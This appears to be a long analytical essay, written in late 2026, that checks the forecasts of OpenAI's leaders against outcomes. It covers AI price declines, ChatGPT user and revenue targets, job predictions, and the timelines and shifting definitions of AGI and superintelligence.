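AI itself did become much cheaper. Altman wrote in *Three Observations*, which Willison (2025) dates to 9 February 2025, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He was describing a trend, so this is a forecast only in that he expected the trend to continue.

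Prices have kept falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. That price fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, did so for 0.04 cents a question.

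The average covers a wide range. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for games. The decline is also fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to less than fivefold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year. Altman's figure is in the middle of these estimates, and as a rule of thumb it is a hit so far.

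A reader of Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so prices may have fallen further than costs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a projection that OpenAI will burn $45 billion in 2026, though much of that may go on building new models rather than serving customers. Altman's claim was about the cost of using AI, which is what the customer pays, so subsidies do not change the verdict. They would matter to a business counting on another ten years of falling prices. Another reader pointed out that real work also involves retries and a person who signs off the result, and those costs probably fall more slowly.

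The example Altman gave for his rule is wrong. He wrote that the price per token, a short piece of text, dropped about 150-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's list prices show a much smaller drop:

| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $30 | $60 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $5 | $15 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | $2.50 | $10 |
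| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 |

GPT-4o cost between a quarter and a twelfth as much as GPT-4. Altman may have been thinking of GPT-4o mini, which was 200 times cheaper than GPT-4 for reading text and 100 times cheaper for writing it, an average of 150. But mini was a smaller model that did worse than GPT-4 on some tests, so it is a poor example of the same level of AI getting cheaper.

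A drop of that size did happen, but slightly later. EconoTimes' *Epoch AI Data Show a 99.5% Drop in Prices* compares the list prices of models that score at least 86 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Between March 2023 and February 2025, the price fell about 200-fold, or about 16-fold a year, which is consistent with Altman's rule even though the example he gave was a bad one.

### A billion users

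OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to have a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*). It had about 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million in late February 2026, and was still just short of a billion at the end of July.

On 31 July OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), that count covered all of the company's products, including its programming tool Codex, so it is not the same measure as ChatGPT's weekly users. Since most of those people use ChatGPT, its weekly figure must have been close behind, which would put the goal about seven months late. US media gave a later target of early 2026, which OpenAI also missed.

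A seven-month delay is small given that OpenAI planned to multiply ChatGPT's weekly users by five in 16 months, from 200 million in August 2024. The number quadrupled in the first 14 months. Growth then slowed as Google and Anthropic improved their products, and the last 100 million users took five months to add.

### Revenue

In autumn 2024, while raising money, OpenAI showed investors a projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025. It took in about $13 billion. The projection was too low, even though companies have a reason to show investors high numbers.

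In November 2025, Altman publicly forecast that OpenAI would end the year with an annualized revenue run rate above $20 billion and reach hundreds of billions by 2030. A run rate extends the revenue of a short period, often a month, to a full year. For a growing company it is higher than the year's actual revenue, so $13 billion in revenue and a $20 billion run rate can both be correct for 2025. OpenAI passed $20 billion, but Altman was forecasting only eight weeks ahead and could see the company's accounts.

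| Claim | Audience | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 (goal) | OpenAI's staff | Just short at the end of July 2026 | Came late |
| $11.6 billion in revenue in 2025 | Investors, 2024 | About $13 billion | Hit |
| Run rate above $20 billion at the end of 2025 | Public, November 2025 | Above $20 billion | Hit |
| Hundreds of billions by 2030 | Public, November 2025 | Run rate of about $50 billion in November 2026 | Open |

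The forecast for 2030 looks harder to meet than it did a few months ago. Forlini, citing a Wall Street Journal report, puts the run rate at the end of November 2026 at roughly $50 billion. That is two and a half times the year-earlier figure, but the run rate had not grown for two months and was about 20% below OpenAI's internal forecast, which must therefore have been a little over $60 billion. OpenAI does not disclose how it calculates its run rate, so these comparisons are approximate.

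### Jobs and one-person companies

OpenAI's leaders have often talked about jobs but have seldom given dates. "Some creative jobs maybe will go away," Murati said in a June 2024 talk, as Lake (2024) reported in *AI could kill creative jobs*. That prediction could hardly turn out false, because it is hedged with "some" and "maybe" and has no deadline. Altman has made bolder predictions, also without giving a year. *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen* quotes him as saying that AI would probably replace most of the jobs people do today and that whole categories would be "totally, totally gone".

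Altman supplied a date afterwards. At an Australian bank's conference in May 2026, he said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs "by now" and was "delighted to be wrong", TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'* reports. Counting this as a miss would be unfair, because he was recalling a belief and nobody can check what he thought at the time or how sure he was.

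It is also hard to tell how many jobs AI has eliminated. In March 2026, Altman said that companies were blaming AI for layoffs whether or not it was the real cause, according to Fortune (2026). An executive who cuts staff because of weak sales may prefer to blame AI. A company can also use AI instead of hiring people, which doesn't show up in layoff counts.

In August 2025, Altman said that one person could now start a company that would reach a billion-dollar valuation, something that used to take "teams of hundreds", Fortune (2025) reported. The claim is not scorable because he said this had become possible, not that someone would do it by a certain year. The examples he gave a year later were far smaller. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* describes one person who built software with an OpenAI model and sold it to 50 customers for about $500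 a month each, or about $300,000 a year in total.

Americans are starting more businesses. They filed over three million applications in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half since records began in 2005. But the boom started during the pandemic, before chatbots were of much use, so AI cannot have caused it, though it may be prolonging it. Applications are also cheap to file, and many of these businesses will never have a customer.

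### "Too ambitious on timelines"

In an interview that the podcaster David Senra released on 23 August 2026, Altman said he had been "wrong about a few things". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time* quotes him as saying that the economy "just has so much inertia" because people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. He welcomed this because it would make the change smoother, but concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines".

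Altman had expected disruption to come quickly after GPT-4 in 2023. As The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* points out, he did not name any forecast that he now thought wrong, so his admission is not enough to score any of them.

Inertia explains part of what happened. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users, but few of them used an agent for their errands when OpenAI offered one. Altman said he still goes through his inbox by hand, although he has Codex and knows using it would be better. He also blamed the industry, calling the lack of a product that changes how people use computers "mostly a product failure".

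But inertia is a convenient explanation for someone who sells AI, because it attributes much of the delay to customers' habits. Agents in 2025 were unreliable on any task that took a person more than about half an hour, so companies that kept their old way of working were often right to do so. Inertia is a more convincing explanation for late 2026, when the models can do much more.

Altman had earlier written in *Three Observations* that "life will go on mostly the same in the short run," and he predicted that people in 2025 would mostly spend their time as they had in 2024. They did, so this forecast was a hit.

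## Did AGI arrive when they said it would?

Greg Brockman thinks AGI arrived in September 2026. It has not arrived by the definition in OpenAI's charter, because people still outperform machines at most paid work. The choice of definition matters more than the dates, because most of the AGI forecasts with dates that OpenAI's leaders and staff made after 2017 are correct under a looser definition and still open under the charter's.

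### Statements from 2017 to 2020

In *The Merge* (December 2017), Altman discussed the year when humans and machines would merge, or when AI or genetically enhanced people would surpass ordinary humans. He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought it would probably happen "sooner than most people think", but he also believed the merge had already begun, because phones and social media feeds were steering people's behavior. These forecasts can't be scored, because the 50-year range came from other people's guesses and a merge that Altman considered already under way has no arrival date to check.

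Brockman was more concrete in July 2019, when Microsoft invested its first billion dollars. His announcement (OpenAI, 2019) describes AGI as a system that can master a field at the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. It gives no date, but Brockman told the Financial Times that OpenAI would spend the money within five years, possibly much faster, on a system that could run an AI model the size of a human brain. That put the deadline in 2024. The claim cannot be scored because researchers disagree on how to compare the size of a neural network with that of a brain.

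OpenAI's employees also voted every year on when AGI would arrive. According to Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, half the lab thought it likely within 15 years, that is, by February 2035. Their estimates differed widely, and they treated the vote mostly as a fun way to bond. The vote is still useful evidence because it was not meant to raise money.

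### Statements from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. A year later, in the podcast interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked what OpenAI would do if AGI came in 2025. Schulman, who led the stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant, did not think it would come that soon, but said it "could be two or three years instead".

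Schulman agreed only that it was reasonable to plan for the possibility of AGI in 2025, though Patel's heading for that part of the conversation, "Plan for AGI 2025", makes it sound as though OpenAI had a date in mind. Schulman also made good guesses about what might hold the models back. He named taste, handling ambiguity and dealing with the physical world, and AI was still weak in all three in 2026.

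Altman twice forecast when AGI would arrive. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* reports that in 2024 he predicted AGI would come within five years and have surprisingly little effect on society. In January 2025 he told Bloomberg Businessweek that it would probably come during the US presidential term ending in January 2029.

That same month he wrote on his blog, as TIME reported, that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Rumors spread that the company had already built it. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his reply: "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." The claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI has no deadline, so it gets no verdict, but it looks overstated. A year later Altman told Forbes that AGI would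 take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", which means OpenAI knew at most roughly how to build it.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Implied window | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Altman | Humans and machines merge, or something surpasses humans | 2025–2075 | "Most guesses" |
| 2019 | Brockman | A system that can run a brain-sized model | By 2024 | None |
| February 2020 (reported) | Half of OpenAI's staff | AGI within 15 years | By February 2035 | "Likely" |
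| May 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | AI exceeds experts in most domains | By May 2033 | "Conceivable" |
| May 2024 | Schulman | AGI in "two or three years" | May 2026 to May 2027 | "Could be" |
| 2024 | Altman | AGI within five years | By 2029 | None reported |
| September 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | 2030 to 2038, or later | "Possible"; "may take longer" |
| November 2024 | Altman | "AGI", when asked what excited him about 2025 | 2025, if it was a forecast | None |
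| January 2025 | Altman | AGI during the presidential term | By January 2029 | "Probably" |
| January 2025 | Altman | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | None | "Confident" |
| June 2025 | Altman | "Unimaginable super intelligence" in 10 or 20 years | 2035–2045 | Unless something goes "hugely wrong" |
| September 2025 | Altman | Models that do things people cannot | By 2030 | "Very surprised" otherwise |

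### Did Altman predict AGI for 2025?

Many people remember the predicted date as 2025 instead. In November 2024 Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, asked Altman what he was excited about in 2025 and what was to come. "AGI," Altman answered. "I'm excited for that." He then said that he and his husband were expecting a child, which excited him more. An account on X posted the clip with a caption saying that Altman expected AGI in 2025, and Futurism also took him to be suggesting that AGI would arrive within the next calendar year.

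That reading has some support, because Tan had asked what was to come and Altman mentioned AGI alongside a child who was due in 2025. But Altman could have been looking forward to working on AGI that year without expecting to finish it. Elsewhere in the interview, which Y Combinator published as *How To Build The Future*, he talked about progress continuing for another three, six or nine years. Two months later he gave Businessweek a four-year window, which would be odd if he expected AGI within twelve months.

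His answer to a question about what excited him was probably flippant and should not count as a forecast. If it does count, it was wrong, because nothing in 2025 met the charter's definition of AGI or the looser one Brockman used later.

### "A few thousand days"

In *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024, Altman wrote that it was possible superintelligence would arrive "in a few thousand days (!)" (quoted in Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). He added that it might take longer, but that he was confident of getting there.

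Counting from the day of the essay, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 5,000 in June 2038. Morris used 2,000 and 5,000 days to illustrate the range. Futurism pointed out that, by one dictionary's definition, "a few" can mean anything from two to eight, and 8,000 days end in August 2046. VentureBeat converted only 1,000 days, about 2.7 years, and compared that with the five years it attributed to most experts, which made the forecast sound much bolder than it was. Altman said in the interview with Tan that nine years would be about 3,500 days. Nine years is closer to 3,300 days, but his remark suggests that he had the early 2030s in mind.

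If superintelligence arrives in 2035, Altman's forecast will have been too early if he meant 3,000 days and correct if he meant 5,000. Even if it never arrives, his sentence won't be false, because he wrote only that it was possible and might take longer. A Brier score doesn't solve this, because the scorer would have to choose both the deadline and the probability, so the result would reflect little of Altman's own judgement.

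His later remarks did not narrow the range. In June 2025, in a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he expected "unimaginable super intelligence" in 10 or 20 years. Three months later he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". Fortune reported this under a headline about AI surpassing human intelligence, a stronger claim than he made.

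Superintelligence usually means AI that is much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. AI in 2026 has not reached that level, so by that definition all of Altman's forecasts of superintelligence are still open. Taken literally, however, his Die Welt forecast has already come true, because the proofs of October 2026 settled problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. He said in the same interview that scientific discoveries beyond unaided humans would "start to feel like" superintelligence.

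### What OpenAI's leaders said as the dates came near

In December 2025 Altman suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that people should agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and move on to superintelligence. "Okay, fine, we built AGIs," he said, though he also described a fuzzy period in which only some people think AGI has been built. Early in 2026 he told Forbes that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI, and afterwards said he meant this as a spiritual statement. Later he dismissed AGI as an irrelevant marketing term.

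Brockman was more specific. Around 1 April 2026, Buntz (2026) quoted him in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* as saying he was "basically 70 to 80% there". He thought it "extremely clear" that AGI would come within a couple of years. He said it would still be uneven, but that AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

Five months later, on 3 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra after its largest training run so far. At the press briefing, Brockman left it to his audience to decide whether the model was AGI, but said, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) quotes his closing words in its title.

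OpenAI itself did not formally declare that it had reached AGI. When a reporter asked about such a declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

### Can AI do almost any task on a computer?

Brockman's description from April is the easiest definition to test. The best evidence in his favor comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model Brockman had launched, scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results from ARC Prize, the test's organizer, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It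 scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

Buntz quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, as saying that language models often have problems outside the kinds of things they were trained on, and that he has seen this since 1998. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to that, and models improved enormously on it in eight months, which counts against his argument. But the gap between the two setups suggests that the model still depends on having the right software around it.

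Marcus also complains that these systems "do stupid things all the time", and the evidence supports him more on this point. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly every time across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

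The lower figure matters because Brockman had talked about the "floor" of what AI can do, meaning its worst performance on ordinary tasks. An office worker who was unreliable on one easy question in seven would need a lot of checking, and one who misread images would struggle with much computer work. Still, the exam makes the models look worse than they are in everyday use, because it consists of questions that some model had already gotten wrong.

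AI models roughly met Brockman's definition by the autumn of 2026 if "able to do" means that a good model usually succeeds at a task when someone sets it up properly, but not if it means that an employer could hand over the work and stop checking. Brockman said "able", so the forecasts deserve credit under his definition, though a stricter scorer could reasonably withhold it.

### The charter's definition

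The charter's bar, most economically valuable work, is higher, because much of that work is physical. Dingel and Neiman, in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020), estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. Even if AI could outperform people in all of those jobs, it would fall slightly short of "most" when measured by wages, and further short in poorer countries, where more people work with their hands.

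Someone arguing that AGI has arrived could answer that physical jobs include desk work too. Nurses write up records and builders prepare estimates, and adding those hours might push the total past half. They could also attribute slow adoption to the economic inertia that Altman described.

But AI does not yet outperform people across all desk work, let alone with high autonomy. METR's 27-hour time horizon covers only tasks with checkable answers, and many jobs consist of longer projects without such answers. Robots cannot yet do the ordinary work of a plumber, a cleaner or a care worker. By the charter's definition, AGI had fairly clearly not arrived by December 2026.

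| Forecast | If AGI means almost any computer task | If AGI means the charter's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Staff vote: by February 2035 | Hit | Open |
| Schulman: May 2026 to May 2027 | Hit | Open |
| Altman, 2024: within five years | Hit | Open |
| Altman, November 2024: 2025, if it was a forecast | Came late | Miss |
| Altman, January 2025: by January 2029 | Hit | Open |

Under the looser definition, AGI also arrived later than Sutskever's private forecast, which implied 2023 to 2025. Schulman's forecast is the most impressive hit because his window was only a year wide, although he hedged with "could be" and so would not have been wrong if AGI had not arrived. Under the charter's definition, AGI will very probably not arrive before his window closes in May 2027.

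### Were OpenAI's people closer than other researchers?

In 2016 Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, surveyed 352 AI experts. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports two of their median forecasts for human-level AI: 2061 for when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and 2138 for when machines could do the same for every occupation. The 77-year gap between answers to nearly the same question suggests that most of the experts had no settled view.

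By 2023 the median for the first version was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, while the median for full automation of occupations was 2116. The field has been moving toward the forecast of OpenAI's staff, who in 2020 had in effect put their median near 2035.

These numbers are not directly comparable, because Grace asked about every task and the charter defines AGI by most valuable work. A person could expect AGI in 2035 and machines that beat people at everything in 2060 without contradiction. Narrower questions are a fairer test. In 2016 the experts' median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. AI did it by 2026. Sutskever had expected AI to prove a long-standing theorem by July 2020, so he was wrong by about six years, compared with forty for the 2016 panel.

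When Alexander checked the researchers' 2016 forecasts in 2023, he found no consistent bias. Six milestones had come earlier than expected and six later. The 2022 panel did much worse. It expected five of the milestones to take four to ten years, but ChatGPT met them about three months after the survey.

Under the looser definition, OpenAI's staff were clearly more accurate than their field and, if anything, too cautious, since half of them did not think AGI likely even within 15 years. Nobody can say yet who was more accurate under the charter's definition. Being more accurate also doesn't prove that the staff had better judgement, because people who think AGI is near are more likely to join a company that is trying to build it. OpenAI's staff would probably have given early dates even if AGI were a century away.

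### Did the definition move?

A critic could argue that OpenAI's forecasts look good only because its leaders weakened the definition of AGI as the dates approached. The 2018 charter defined it in terms of most economically valuable work. By April 2026 Brockman was talking about tasks on a computer, which leaves out physical labor, and by September AGI was being called a "spiritual concept". Altman said on the podcast in December 2025 that "we never defined that", although the charter had done so seven years earlier.

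In OpenAI's defense, "AGI" was never a precise term. Fortune (2024) noted that Elon Musk was suing OpenAI on the argument that GPT-4, released in 2023, was already AGI. If he was right, every AGI forecast from 2024 and 2025 was about something that already existed. Brockman's 2019 description of AGI, which referred to mastering fields of study, was also about intellectual work, so he did not later narrow the term to intellectual work for convenience. His 2019 standard was in one respect higher, because it required world experts' skill in more fields than any person has mastered.

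That defense works better for Brockman than for OpenAI. People disagree about AGI because the term is vague, but OpenAI had a written definition that its leaders could have kept to. Anyone who credits them with hits in 2026 should say which definition they are using. Altman has meanwhile made his definition of superintelligence more demanding. In September 2025, a system that could make discoveries beyond unaided humans would have begun to qualify. By December, his candidate definition was a system that could do a better job than any person, even one assisted by AI, as US president, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory.

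OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft also contained a clause triggered by AGI, so formally declaring AGI would have affected both companies' business. Brockman told reporters at the Astra briefing that the clause was gone. Without that clause, he could welcome them to the AGI era without OpenAI having to prove the claim to Microsoft.
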